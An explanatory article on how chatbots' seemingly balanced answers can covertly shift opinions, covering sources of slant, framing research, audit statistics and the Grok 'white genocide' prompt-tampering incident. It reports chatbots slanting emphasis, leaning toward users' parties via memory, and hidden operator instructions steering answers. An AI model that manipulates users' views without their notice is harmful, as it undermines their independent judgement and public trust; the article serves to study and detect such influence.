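# Detecting covert opinion change by chatbots that give balanced answers

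## What covert opinion change is, and why chatbots give both sides

Covert opinion change is a shift in a person's opinion that a chatbot causes in a way the person does not recognise. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to hold a conversation. If a user asks whether cities should cap rents, these chatbots will usually give a balanced answer, which presents more than one side and states no position.

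An answer that gives both sides can still favour one of them. Suppose a chatbot's reply on rent caps has four detailed paragraphs on why landlords stop building and two sentences on the tenants who can stay in their homes. Both sides are present, and every statement may be true. An undecided reader could end up mildly opposed to rent caps, and would probably say they had thought it over. One lopsided reply proves little, because a chatbot seldom words an answer the same way twice. Slant is a systematic tendency of answers to favour one side, by any means.

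### What counts as covert

Opinion change means the difference between what someone thinks after using a chatbot and what they would have thought without it. A chatbot can therefore affect someone whose view stays the same, if they would otherwise have read a newspaper article that changed it. The term covers changes for better or worse, including those that come from learning a relevant fact.

Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change someone's mind with a message. It can be open, as with a campaign leaflet, whose readers know what it is for. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about where it begins. Covert influence is influence that its target does not recognise. A user might not notice that an answer favoured one side, or might notice but not realise that their own view had shifted as a result. The change is covert in both cases,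 so a study that only asks people whether an answer seemed biased will miss those who noticed the bias but not its effect on them.

"Covert" here means that the user doesn't notice the influence, not that someone is hiding it. A model can pick up a slant in training that nobody asked for and nobody at the company knows about (a latent slant). For a user reading about rent caps, the effect is the same as if a landlords' association had paid for the slant. Intent is also very hard to establish from outside, because researchers can collect answers and measure opinions but usually can't find out anyone's motives.

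The companies' statements differ on whether a slant has to be intended. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it wants to avoid a model that gives certain views an unfair advantage, for instance by "overtly or subtly arguing more persuasively for one side". This description includes unintended slants. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that its model should not manipulate users or "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction". Concealing something to nudge someone implies a purpose, so that sentence would not cover a latent slant, although OpenAI's separate commitment to objective answers by default still would.

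Because the definition leaves out intent, it includes harmless cases, such as someone who reads a fair summary, changes their mind for good reasons and forgets where the reasons came from. Whether a case of covert opinion change is harmful therefore has to be judged after it is detected.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election-related information range from 8% to 40%, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (2026). The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center and the high one from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. With roughly 270 million adults in the country, that is between about 20 million and more than 100 million people.

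The Princeton researchers attribute the spread to how the question is worded, and wording could plausibly have that much effect. "Election-related information" might mean only advice on whom to vote for, or it might also cover looking up when the polls close. Fewer people will say they do something regularly than will say they have ever done it. "AI" might mean a chatbot that the respondent deliberately opened, or any product that contains a language model.

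That last ambiguity could be the largest. The two figures may leave out the AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results. The Princeton researchers cite a Pew finding that 65% of Americans come across these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who searched for a candidate's name and read the summary may well not think they had asked an AI about politics.

None of these numbers measures the share of people who ask a chatbot a contested question and read a balanced answer. That share could be well under 40%, but it could also exceed 8%, because many contested questions (rent caps, vaccines, whether tariffs raise prices) aren't tied to an election.

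### How training produces a balanced answer

After only its first stage of training, a language model continues text in whatever voice seems to fit, and does not give balanced answers. In *The Neutral Mask*, the political scientist Tam (2026) gave two versions of a small model from 2024 the opening "Abortion access in America should be". The version with only the first stage of training continued with "a right, not a privilege", while the finished version gave a neutral summary of the main arguments.

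The difference comes from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Developers first train the model on examples of good replies. Then they, or another model working from written criteria, compare pairs of replies to the same request and mark which is better. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the chatbot is trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, pursues the same objective by training the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Either way, features that make a reply more likely to be preferred become more common in the chatbot's replies.

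Chatbots learn to give both sides from the criteria used to compare their replies in training. One of the training principles that Anthropic (2023) published is to choose the response with the most "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". If raters prefer two-sided replies on abortion to one-sided ones often enough, the chatbot learns to give two-sided replies. But raters can only penalise what they notice. A rater who sees arguments for and against under tidy headings, and does not notice that one set is weaker, will mark the reply as balanced, and the training will reinforce both the layout and the lean.

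In a step it calls character training, Anthropic rewards replies that fit a written list of traits. One trait is to try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic also puts a system prompt, a set of instructions the user did not write, before every conversation on its own site. It says these instructions can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof.

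### What the developers publish

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks, in terms their supporters would accept. Claude should also try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Some questions, such as whether the earth is flat, don't call for a balanced answer, so someone has to decide which questions are still open. A model can therefore favour one side by treating an open question as settled, or by presenting both sides of a settled one.

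In April 2026 the company restated the principle as equal "depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" for different political viewpoints. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) traces it to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document made up mostly of considerations for the model to weigh, with relatively few fixed rules.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, removed most of the detailed rules on style but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers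 may openly request an answer from one point of view, but the model's guess at what a person would like to hear does not count as such a request.

Even before the new layout, the April 2025 version of the Model Spec separated defaults that only an explicit request can switch off from weaker guidelines that context alone can override (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks for pirate talk implicitly waives the guideline against swearing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, Mowshowitz (2026) finds both tiers still in place. So past chats that suggest a user is a socialist don't count as a request for a socialist account of rent caps, and under the Spec the chatbot should give the ordinary objective one.

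Refusing to answer would be simpler than giving both sides, but OpenAI said in an earlier revision of its Model Spec that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* singles out that line as a major shift. Anthropic likewise counts refusing to engage with some arguments as a way of favouring the others. Developers also face political pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality work while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI". A balanced answer is probably the least likely to get a company into trouble with either party, so developers have a reason to care about how balanced an answer looks, regardless of how it affects the reader.

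All of this describes aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic publishes scores from a paired-prompt test, which sends a model matching requests from opposing sides and compares the answers. In April 2026 it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that by October Anthropic was giving 99% for its 5.5 models. The site found no number of pairs or margin of error for that run on the pages it checked. A high score means that users who want help arguing for rent caps get similar service to users who want help arguing against them. It is only indirect evidence about the answer someone gets to a single neutral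 question.

### Four places slant can come from

The first source of slant is training. Tam lists possible causes of the political lean that other researchers have reported in language models: the text the model learned from, the preferences of the people who rated its replies, and side effects of post-training itself. Slant from training carries over into every product built on the model, although other influences may mask it.

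An operator's hidden instruction is another. Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a news app or a customer-service window, and that company can give the model text that the user never sees. Anthropic says in a footnote that customers who use Claude through its programming interface need not follow its standards on even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values and perspectives, within its usage policy. Anthropic uses the same channel to ask for balance on its own site. An operator with a view on rent caps could use it to ask for answers that favor that view but keep their balanced form.

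The web pages a chatbot retrieves can also slant its answers. A model's training stops at some date, so it has to search for anything more recent. When Anthropic tested more than 600 questions about the 2026 midterm elections, Opus 4.7 ran a web search on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. Many of the questions were factual, such as who was standing, so the rate may be different for arguments about policy. When a model does search, its answer depends partly on which pages came up that day and what their writers chose to emphasise. Even a neutral model would give a slanted answer if it faithfully summarised five articles from one side.

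The last source is adaptation to the individual user. ChatGPT tailors conversations using details it remembers from earlier ones, including some the user never asked it to keep. The Center for Information Technology Policy says that even with memory off, models can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data. In its audit of 160 people's accounts just before the midterms, answers with memory on leaned slightly further toward the user's own party. The reorganised Spec may make this harder to spot. In Mowshowitz's summary, its new guidance on context has the model use what it knows about a person "silently or naturally" where possible. That makes conversation more pleasant, but it also removes the cue that would tell users why their answer differs from someone else's.

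One answer can carry slant from all four sources at once, and its wording doesn't show which source the slant came from. Auditors also have to look for each kind differently. They can test for a trained-in lean by sending questions to the bare model through the programming interface, but this bypasses the operator's instructions and the user's history, and the Princeton researchers criticize existing audits for relying on it. A lean that comes from one person's chat history shows up only in that person's account.

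### Measuring an effect on opinion

Researchers can find slant in a chatbot's answers without knowing whether anyone's opinion changed. To find out, they have to estimate what people would have thought without the chatbot. Nobody can observe this for any single person, so the standard solution is a randomised experiment.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to two groups. The first group discusses rent caps with a chatbot. The second, the control group, discusses cooking with the same chatbot. Everyone then rates their support for rent caps from 0 to 100. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, what they saw on the news that morning and everything else, so a difference in their ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the conversation. Say the control group averages 50 and the rent-cap group 45.

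Whether five points is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread: for a typical bell-shaped set of ratings, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the SD here is 25 points, then

effect = (45 − 50) ÷ 25 = −0.2 SD.

On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, the same effect would be 0.3 points. Researchers report effects in SDs so that they can compare studies that asked their questions differently. An effect of 0.2 SD is small for any one person, but across millions of users it could decide a close vote. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who discussed rent caps will be the less supportive of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

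Detecting small effects takes a large experiment. With 50 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least five points about one time in three, but with 1,000 in each, a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. The average effect can also be misleading, because it is zero if a chatbot pushes left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right by the same amount.

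Researchers also use SDs to describe chatbots' answers, which is easy to confuse with using them to measure opinion change. The Center for Information Technology Policy reports that personalisation moved ChatGPT's answers 0.10 SD toward the user's side. That figure is based on scores from model judges, which are language models that rate another model's answers. It measures a shift in the answers, not in readers' opinions.

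What an experiment measures depends on its control group. Comparing people who talked about rent caps with people who talked about cooking measures the effect of the whole conversation, including anything true and useful that people learned. Isolating the effect of slant would require a control group that reads an unslanted answer about rent caps. Someone would have to write that answer, which the experiment would treat as neutral, and people who disagree about rent caps may well disagree about whether it is.

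## How a balanced answer can move opinion without showing it

Long before chatbots existed, researchers who studied newspapers and television called influence through emphasis "framing". *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can make a point more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol.

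Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first had a certain outcome, and the second offered a one-in-three chance that everyone would live. When the researchers described the first programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described it as resulting in 400 deaths, 22% did. Both descriptions are true, so a fact-checker would pass either.

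People in that experiment had little information beyond the text. Someone who knows a lot about housing can supply the arguments that an answer on rent caps leaves out. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because what stands out to readers also depends on the ideas they already have. But he thinks most people are not well informed about most political questions, which leaves them open to framing. People who ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know much about it are probably even more open to framing.

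An answer that presents two sides can still frame an issue by leaving out other options. Before the 1991 Gulf War, according to Entman, American news reported a real dispute between two policies: war now, or sanctions now and probably war later. Leading politicians did not argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so it fell outside the debate. A chatbot could similarly weigh rent caps against no rent caps without mentioning more public housing, which the reader might have preferred. Entman concluded that journalists could follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, with a few opposing facts scattered through the story. He also criticised researchers who simply count positive and negative statements, because this gives a point in the headline the same weight as one in the last paragraph.

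### Six ways to favour one side

An answer can favour a side by its choice of arguments. An answer about rent caps, for example, might cover their effect on construction but not on how often tenants have to move. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) put 28 contested questions to eight models and compared the answers with a professional debater's list of up to seven arguments per side. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average. Every answer leaves out some arguments, so a missing argument is weak evidence of slant.

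An answer can also move opinion through the order of its arguments. The answer might begin with landlords selling up and reach the tenants later. Some argument has to come first, so a single answer proves little here too. Averaged over the eight models, the opening argument was libertarian rather than authoritarian in 62.5% of answers to social questions, and left rather than right in 57.3% of answers to economic questions. Picking an opening at random from the debater's list would give roughly 52% and 53%, because the list had slightly more arguments on those sides. The economic difference is therefore small and rests on only nine topics.

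Order also matters within a sentence. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give the example of a speech that was warmly received and contained controversial claims. A sentence about the speech leaves a worse impression if it ends on the claims than if it ends on the reception, even when the words are the same.

An answer can also give one side more space, for example a paragraph with two studies on housing supply and then one line on displaced families. This mechanism has the best experimental support. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing persuasive messages, such as whether to use humour or metaphor. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive on average than messages with less. The average correlation between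 the version people read and how far it persuaded them was 0.225, equivalent to a difference of nearly half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. The amount of evidence was also one of only two choices for which they could expect a similar new study to find an effect in the same direction 95% of the time. The experiments varied the evidence in messages that argued for a position, so the effect in a two-sided answer could well be different.

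A balanced answer can also word one side's claims more firmly than the other's. "Rent caps reduce construction" is firmer than "tenants' groups argue that caps may prevent displacement", and a reader could easily take the first as a finding and the second as an opinion. The evidence that this persuades readers is weaker. The closest match in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review is the intensity of a message's language, which made almost no difference (r = 0.018 across 15 studies). But language can be confident without being intense, as in the calm, flat assertions that chatbots often write.

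An answer can add caveats to only one side's evidence. For example, it might report without comment a study showing that construction fell, then add that critics question the methods of a study showing that tenants stayed put. Those critics may exist and may be right, but the answer is slanted because the chatbot didn't check whether the first study has critics too. Phan and colleagues sort such techniques into seven categories and describe the techniques as "individually defensible".

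Finally, an answer can raise a point only to rebut it: "Supporters say that caps keep families in their homes, but most would have stayed anyway." An auditor who only checked which arguments came up would count this in the supporters' favour, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan recorded dismissals separately. In one answer they annotate, Grok 4 covered both sides of a proposal to abolish something but dismissed the arguments for abolition. Across all the models, answers to social questions dismissed 9.6% of the authoritarian arguments they opened with and 2.0% of the libertarian ones. On economic questions, they dismissed 5.4% of right-wing openings and 2.4% of left-wing ones. These dismissals may have been fair, since some arguments are worse than others. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say they measured emphasis and did not judge whether the arguments were sound.

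The six can favour different sides within the same answer. An answer might present the landlords' case first, but give the tenants' case more space and attach its only caveat to the landlords' best study. There is no agreed way to weigh order, space and caveats against each other, so it may be unclear which side such an answer favours.

### Messages that mention the other side

Raising a point in order to rebut it is an old technique that psychologists have tested many times. They call a message one-sided if it makes only its own case, and two-sided if it also brings up opposing arguments. A two-sided message is refutational if it tries to rebut those arguments and non-refutational if it only mentions them.

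*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared all three kinds using 17 messages. Refutational two-sided messages persuaded most, followed by one-sided messages and then non-refutational two-sided messages. Jackson and Allen's 1987 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) and O'Keefe's larger one in 1999 found the same order. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones by an average r of 0.08 (about 0.16 SDs) across 42 studies, while non-refutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones by 0.05 (about 0.10 SDs) across 65 studies.

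If these averages carry over to chatbots, an answer that mentions the case for rent caps and rebuts it would turn more readers against caps than an answer that never mentions that case, and it would also look fairer. An answer that mentions the case without rebutting it would move readers less than a one-sided answer, which is roughly what supporters of balanced answers would hope.

At first sight, O'Keefe's later work with Hoeken undermines this. Their average for two-sided against one-sided messages, across 107 studies and 20,111 people, is r = −0.002, which is as close to nothing as one could ask for. But these are the 1999 studies again, with both kinds of two-sided message in one pool, and the two effects cancel:

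(42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) ÷ 107 ≈ 0.001

So the zero doesn't mean that rebuttal makes no difference. The wide variation in results is a more serious problem. For a new study like those in the pool, O'Keefe and Hoeken's 95% prediction interval (the range where its effect should fall) runs from r = −0.277 to 0.273, or more than half an SD in either direction. Some of that spread comes from mixing the two kinds of message, but separating studies by their conditions seldom made the direction of the effect predictable. Of 93 averages they calculated for a single condition, such as one type of audience or message, 90 had intervals that included both gains and losses. Rebutting the other side persuades a little better on average, but nobody can predict whether it will in a particular answer.

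O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that their figures compare the persuasiveness of two versions of a message, so the difference can be small even when both versions are highly persuasive. This is the right comparison for studying slant, because a user who asks about rent caps will read some answer either way.

The messages in these experiments also argued for a position, whereas a chatbot's balanced answer states none. Leaving out the conclusion seems to make a message less persuasive. Across 17 studies in another of O'Keefe's reviews, messages that spelled out their conclusion persuaded more than the same messages without it, by an r of about 0.10. On that evidence, a chatbot would turn more people against rent caps by openly opposing them. But at least some of those messages were obvious attempts to persuade even without the conclusion. One of the studies compared public service announcements about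 AIDS with and without an explicit recommendation to use condoms, and the aim of both versions was probably clear to most viewers. A balanced answer might hide the fact that anyone is being persuaded at all, and these studies did not test how that affects persuasion.

### Resistance depends on noticing

People defend themselves against persuasion when they recognise it. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. For example, a customer who realises that "only two left at this price" is a sales technique interprets it differently the next time.

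Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested what happens when a persuasion tactic is hard to recognise. Earlier studies had found that asking people whether they intend to do something can change whether they do it. Williams and colleagues asked marketing students how likely they were to floss in the next week. Some saw only the question, while others also saw a line naming its sponsor, either the American Dental Association or an invented Association of Dental Products Manufacturers. A control group answered a question about fatty food instead. A week later, everyone reported how often they had flossed.

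| Question about flossing | Times flossed in the week |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 6.41 |
| No sponsor | 10.00 |
| Dental association as sponsor | 8.30 |
| Manufacturers as sponsor | 1.75 |

The question was worded the same way each time. In a separate test, other students rated how far such questions were meant to persuade them, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.43 with no sponsor, 3.20 with a professional association and 5.89 with a self-interested sponsor. So the effect shrank as suspicion rose and then reversed, with students who saw the self-interested sponsor flossing less than students who were not asked the question. A parallel question about eating fatty food also lost most of its effect when the sponsor was a self-interested fruit growers' association, but it did not backfire.

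The effect sizes deserve some scepticism because only 205 students completed the experiment, spread over six versions of the question, and they reported their own behaviour. Other research supports the general pattern, though unevenly. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, finds that in most studies people who recognise persuasion resist it more and think less well of the marketer, though results vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that telling people content was sponsored lowered their opinion of the brand.

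A balanced answer from a chatbot is much like the question that had no sponsor. It doesn't ask the reader to agree with anything, and it includes the arguments of people who disagree. As far as most users know, the company behind it has no stake in rent caps. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers want to achieve with them. Such knowledge is of limited use against a latent slant, because there is no motive behind the slant for a suspicious user to work out.

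Some people distrust chatbots on politics whatever the answer says, and may be on their guard anyway, but general distrust can make people overcorrect. The students who saw the manufacturers' name ended up below the control group, and a user who wrongly suspects a fair answer could likewise move away from the side they think it favours. Even when suspicion is justified, acting on it takes effort. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, people corrected for a question's influence only if they had enough attention to spare. Experiments are needed to tell whether users of a slanted chatbot notice the slant at all.

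### Why one answer reveals so little

To see that an answer is slanted, a user would need something to compare it with. The natural comparison is a neutral chatbot's answer to the same question, which the user never sees. Regenerating the answer doesn't help much, because the new one comes from the same model and will tend to lean the same way. Asking a different company's chatbot is better, but if the two disagree, the user can't tell which one is slanted, and if they agree, both may be slanted the same way.

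Examining the answer more closely doesn't solve the problem either, because each choice has an innocent explanation. One argument had to come first, and here it was the construction argument. The caveat on the tenants' study was accurate. Phan and colleagues conclude that the bias is visible only when someone looks at many answers together.

Slant in how often a chatbot uses each framing is harder to catch than censorship. If a chatbot never mentioned the compliance costs of a regulation, a user could discover the gap by asking about them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes how an operator could instead make some framings more likely without ruling any out. For example, one framing of a regulation stresses consumer protection and accountability, while another stresses paperwork and cost. Suppose a neutral model leads with each half the time, and an altered one leads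 with consumer protection 60% of the time. The neutral model could have given any of the altered model's answers. Camargo's argument is theoretical and includes no evidence that any company does this, but a latent slant would look the same from outside.

How many answers it takes to find a slant is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an auditor can give every answer a slant score. A neutral model's scores average 0 with an SD of 1, and a slanted model's scores average 0.2 with the same spread, both in the usual bell shape. The auditor takes one answer from each model, without knowing which is which, and guesses that the higher score belongs to the slanted one. The difference between the two scores has an average of 0.2 and an SD of √2, or about 1.41. As with two people picked from groups whose opinions differ by 0.2 SD, the chance that the guess is right is

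Φ(0.2 ÷ 1.41) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Even so, this auditor has a reliable score and an answer from a neutral model to hold beside the slanted one. A user has neither.

Averaging many answers makes a small slant easier to detect, because their random differences largely cancel. The typical error in an average, called the standard error, is the SD divided by the square root of the number of answers. For 400 independent answers with an SD of 1, it is 1 ÷ √400 = 0.05. A slant of 0.2 should therefore put the model's average about 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4 standard errors from the neutral mean. A neutral model's average would be at least that far away, in either direction, in about one of every 16,000 sets of 400 answers.

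| Answers averaged from each model | Standard error of each average | Expected distance from a known neutral mean | Chance of picking out the slanted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.2 standard errors | 56% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 1 standard error | 76% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2 standard errors | 92% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 standard errors | 99.8% |

Each user sees too few answers to notice a pattern that could be affecting all users. An auditor can collect 400 answers in an afternoon, but someone who asks a chatbot one contested question a week would need nearly eight years to see that many, and would have to remember how each one was put together.

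Real audits are harder than the table suggests, partly because the expected gap is 4 standard errors only if the auditor already knows the neutral mean. If the auditor has to estimate it from 400 answers by a comparison model, both averages contain error and the expected gap falls to about 2.8 standard errors. Getting back to 4 would take 800 answers from each model.

The answers also have to be independent, and answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan collected five answers from each model for every topic and length limit, which is a sensible way to see how much a model varies. But 400 answers made up of five each to 80 questions contain less information than answers to 400 different questions. If half the variation in scores comes from the question, they are worth only

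400 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 133

independent answers, and the expected distance drops from 4 standard errors to 2.3. An auditor who only cares about those 80 questions, and knows what a neutral score would be on each, can ignore this. One who wants to say something about contested questions in general should spend the money on more questions instead of more repeats.

Neither correction deals with the hardest assumption, which is that the reference point (the score the auditor treats as neutral) is correct. If it is off by 0.2 SD, a neutral model's mean score would be 4 standard errors from it after 400 answers and 8 after 1,600, so collecting more answers would make the auditor more confident of a slant that doesn't exist.

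## How this differs from false information

Fact-checkers rarely have to work out what a neutral answer would look like. If a chatbot states that rents fell by 10% after a city capped them, they can look up the rents. The statement is right or wrong whatever else the chatbot wrote. Slant depends on how much space each fact gets, and people can agree on every fact about rent caps while disagreeing about how much space each deserves.

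| | False information | Slant in balanced answers |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | A particular claim | A pattern of emphasis |
| What to check | One statement, against the evidence | Many answers, against a reference point |
| Who can check it | Anyone who can get at the evidence | Someone who can collect many answers, or the company |
| Remedy | Correct, label or remove the claim | Change the model, its instructions or its sources, then test again |

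Researchers can now check very large numbers of claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from chatbots' messages. A version of the model with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. But an answer with four accurate paragraphs about landlords and two accurate sentences about tenants could score 100 on every claim, because the procedure doesn't check for omitted arguments. It can also miss false balance, which makes a settled question look open, for the same reason.

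Testers can also start from known falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots every quarter on false claims in the news. In January 2026, it found that 11 leading AI tools repeated these claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar test, in which chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot could fail by repeating a false narrative as true or by not challenging a question that assumed it. These tests depend on a list of false claims, so they can miss a slanted answer that contains none.

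The company Forum AI graded chatbots' answers for accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the election answers from four chatbots failed on at least one of the three, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. If only answers with factual errors failed on accuracy, more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources, and a fact-checker would have passed them. However, Forum AI had to decide what an unbiased answer would look like in order to grade for bias.

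### A case that users noticed at once

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The episode lasted a few hours. Users of the social network X, where Grok replies to public posts, reported it the same day and shared screenshots, according to Samaa TV's *Grok chatbot updated after white genocide comments*. When one user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" (SpaceDaily).

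xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change and said that someone had got around its review process. xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

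A hidden instruction made Grok bring up South African politics in reply to a question about baseball statistics, so users could tell from a single reply that something was wrong, without a fact-checker or a second chatbot. If the instruction had told Grok to stress attacks on farmers only when someone asked about South Africa, and to mention the other side as well, a single reply would have looked ordinary.

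Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, draw the same contrast between Grok's behaviour and subtle emphasis on some sources or arguments. They add that a chatbot risks losing users if it raises a political topic unprompted, so a company that wanted to influence people would have a commercial reason to avoid Grok's approach. xAI's remedies would also be less effective against subtler cases. Outsiders can find a slanted instruction in a published prompt, but a latent slant would not appear there.

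### Corrections and labels

Corrections have limits even when a claim is false. In *Using a mental model approach to undercut the effects of exposure*, Jamieson (2025) notes that misconceptions can keep influencing people after a correction, and that the people who encountered a misconception may not see the correction.

It is hard even to write a correction for a slanted answer, because no sentence in it needs to be withdrawn. A company that discovered a slant on rent caps could tell users that its chatbot's answers in March said too little about tenants. But each user had read a different answer, some of them fair, and landlords might reply that tenants had got the attention they deserved. The company can fix future answers, but it can't easily undo the effect of the old ones.

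A warning could instead go on the chatbot itself. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their side made it less persuasive. Such a warning can therefore have an effect, but here it weakened attempts to correct misconceptions. A general warning applies equally to slanted and fair answers, so it may lead users to dismiss accurate information. It may also have no effect. In experiments with slanted autocomplete suggestions, described in a later section, warnings did not stop opinions from shifting.

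Having more people check chatbot answers helps more with false claims than with slant. Allen (2024), in *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, says that professional fact-checkers can't keep up with the volume of misinformation and that many people think fact-checkers have a liberal bias. Her research suggests that politically balanced groups of ordinary people could help. Such a group could also judge whether an answer on rent caps seems lopsided, but one answer would tell them little about the chatbot. Partisanship may also affect their judgements, as it did in the pilot of Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, where users were more likely to challenge posts by people they disagreed with politically. This could be a bigger problem when people judge emphasis, because there is no fact to settle the argument.

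### Accurate stories on Facebook

Accurate information can have a larger effect than false information if many more people see it. In *Science* in May 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated these effects for stories about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook. They combined each story's effect on a person who saw it with its number of views.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured the effects of vaccine content. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation, and said before and after how willing they were to get vaccinated. A single piece of misinformation lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average, but some pieces lowered it much more than others, and being false was not enough to make a piece effective.

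The second experiment tested 90 widely shared articles on another 10,122 people. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, how politically favourable it was to either party, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. Once the researchers accounted for that, the effects of false and true headlines did not differ significantly.

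The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links from the first three months of 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the links received 2.7 billion views, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, went to links that fact-checkers had flagged. A single *Chicago Tribune* story received 54.9 million views. It was headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", with a note that the authorities were investigating.

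Across Facebook's 233 million US users, the flagged links averaged about 0.04 views each. Multiplying by the average effect from the first experiment gives

(8.7 million ÷ 233 million) × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 percentage points,

which is close to the researchers' own estimate of 0.05. For unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives their estimate as 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. A flagged link did more harm each time someone saw it, but few people did.

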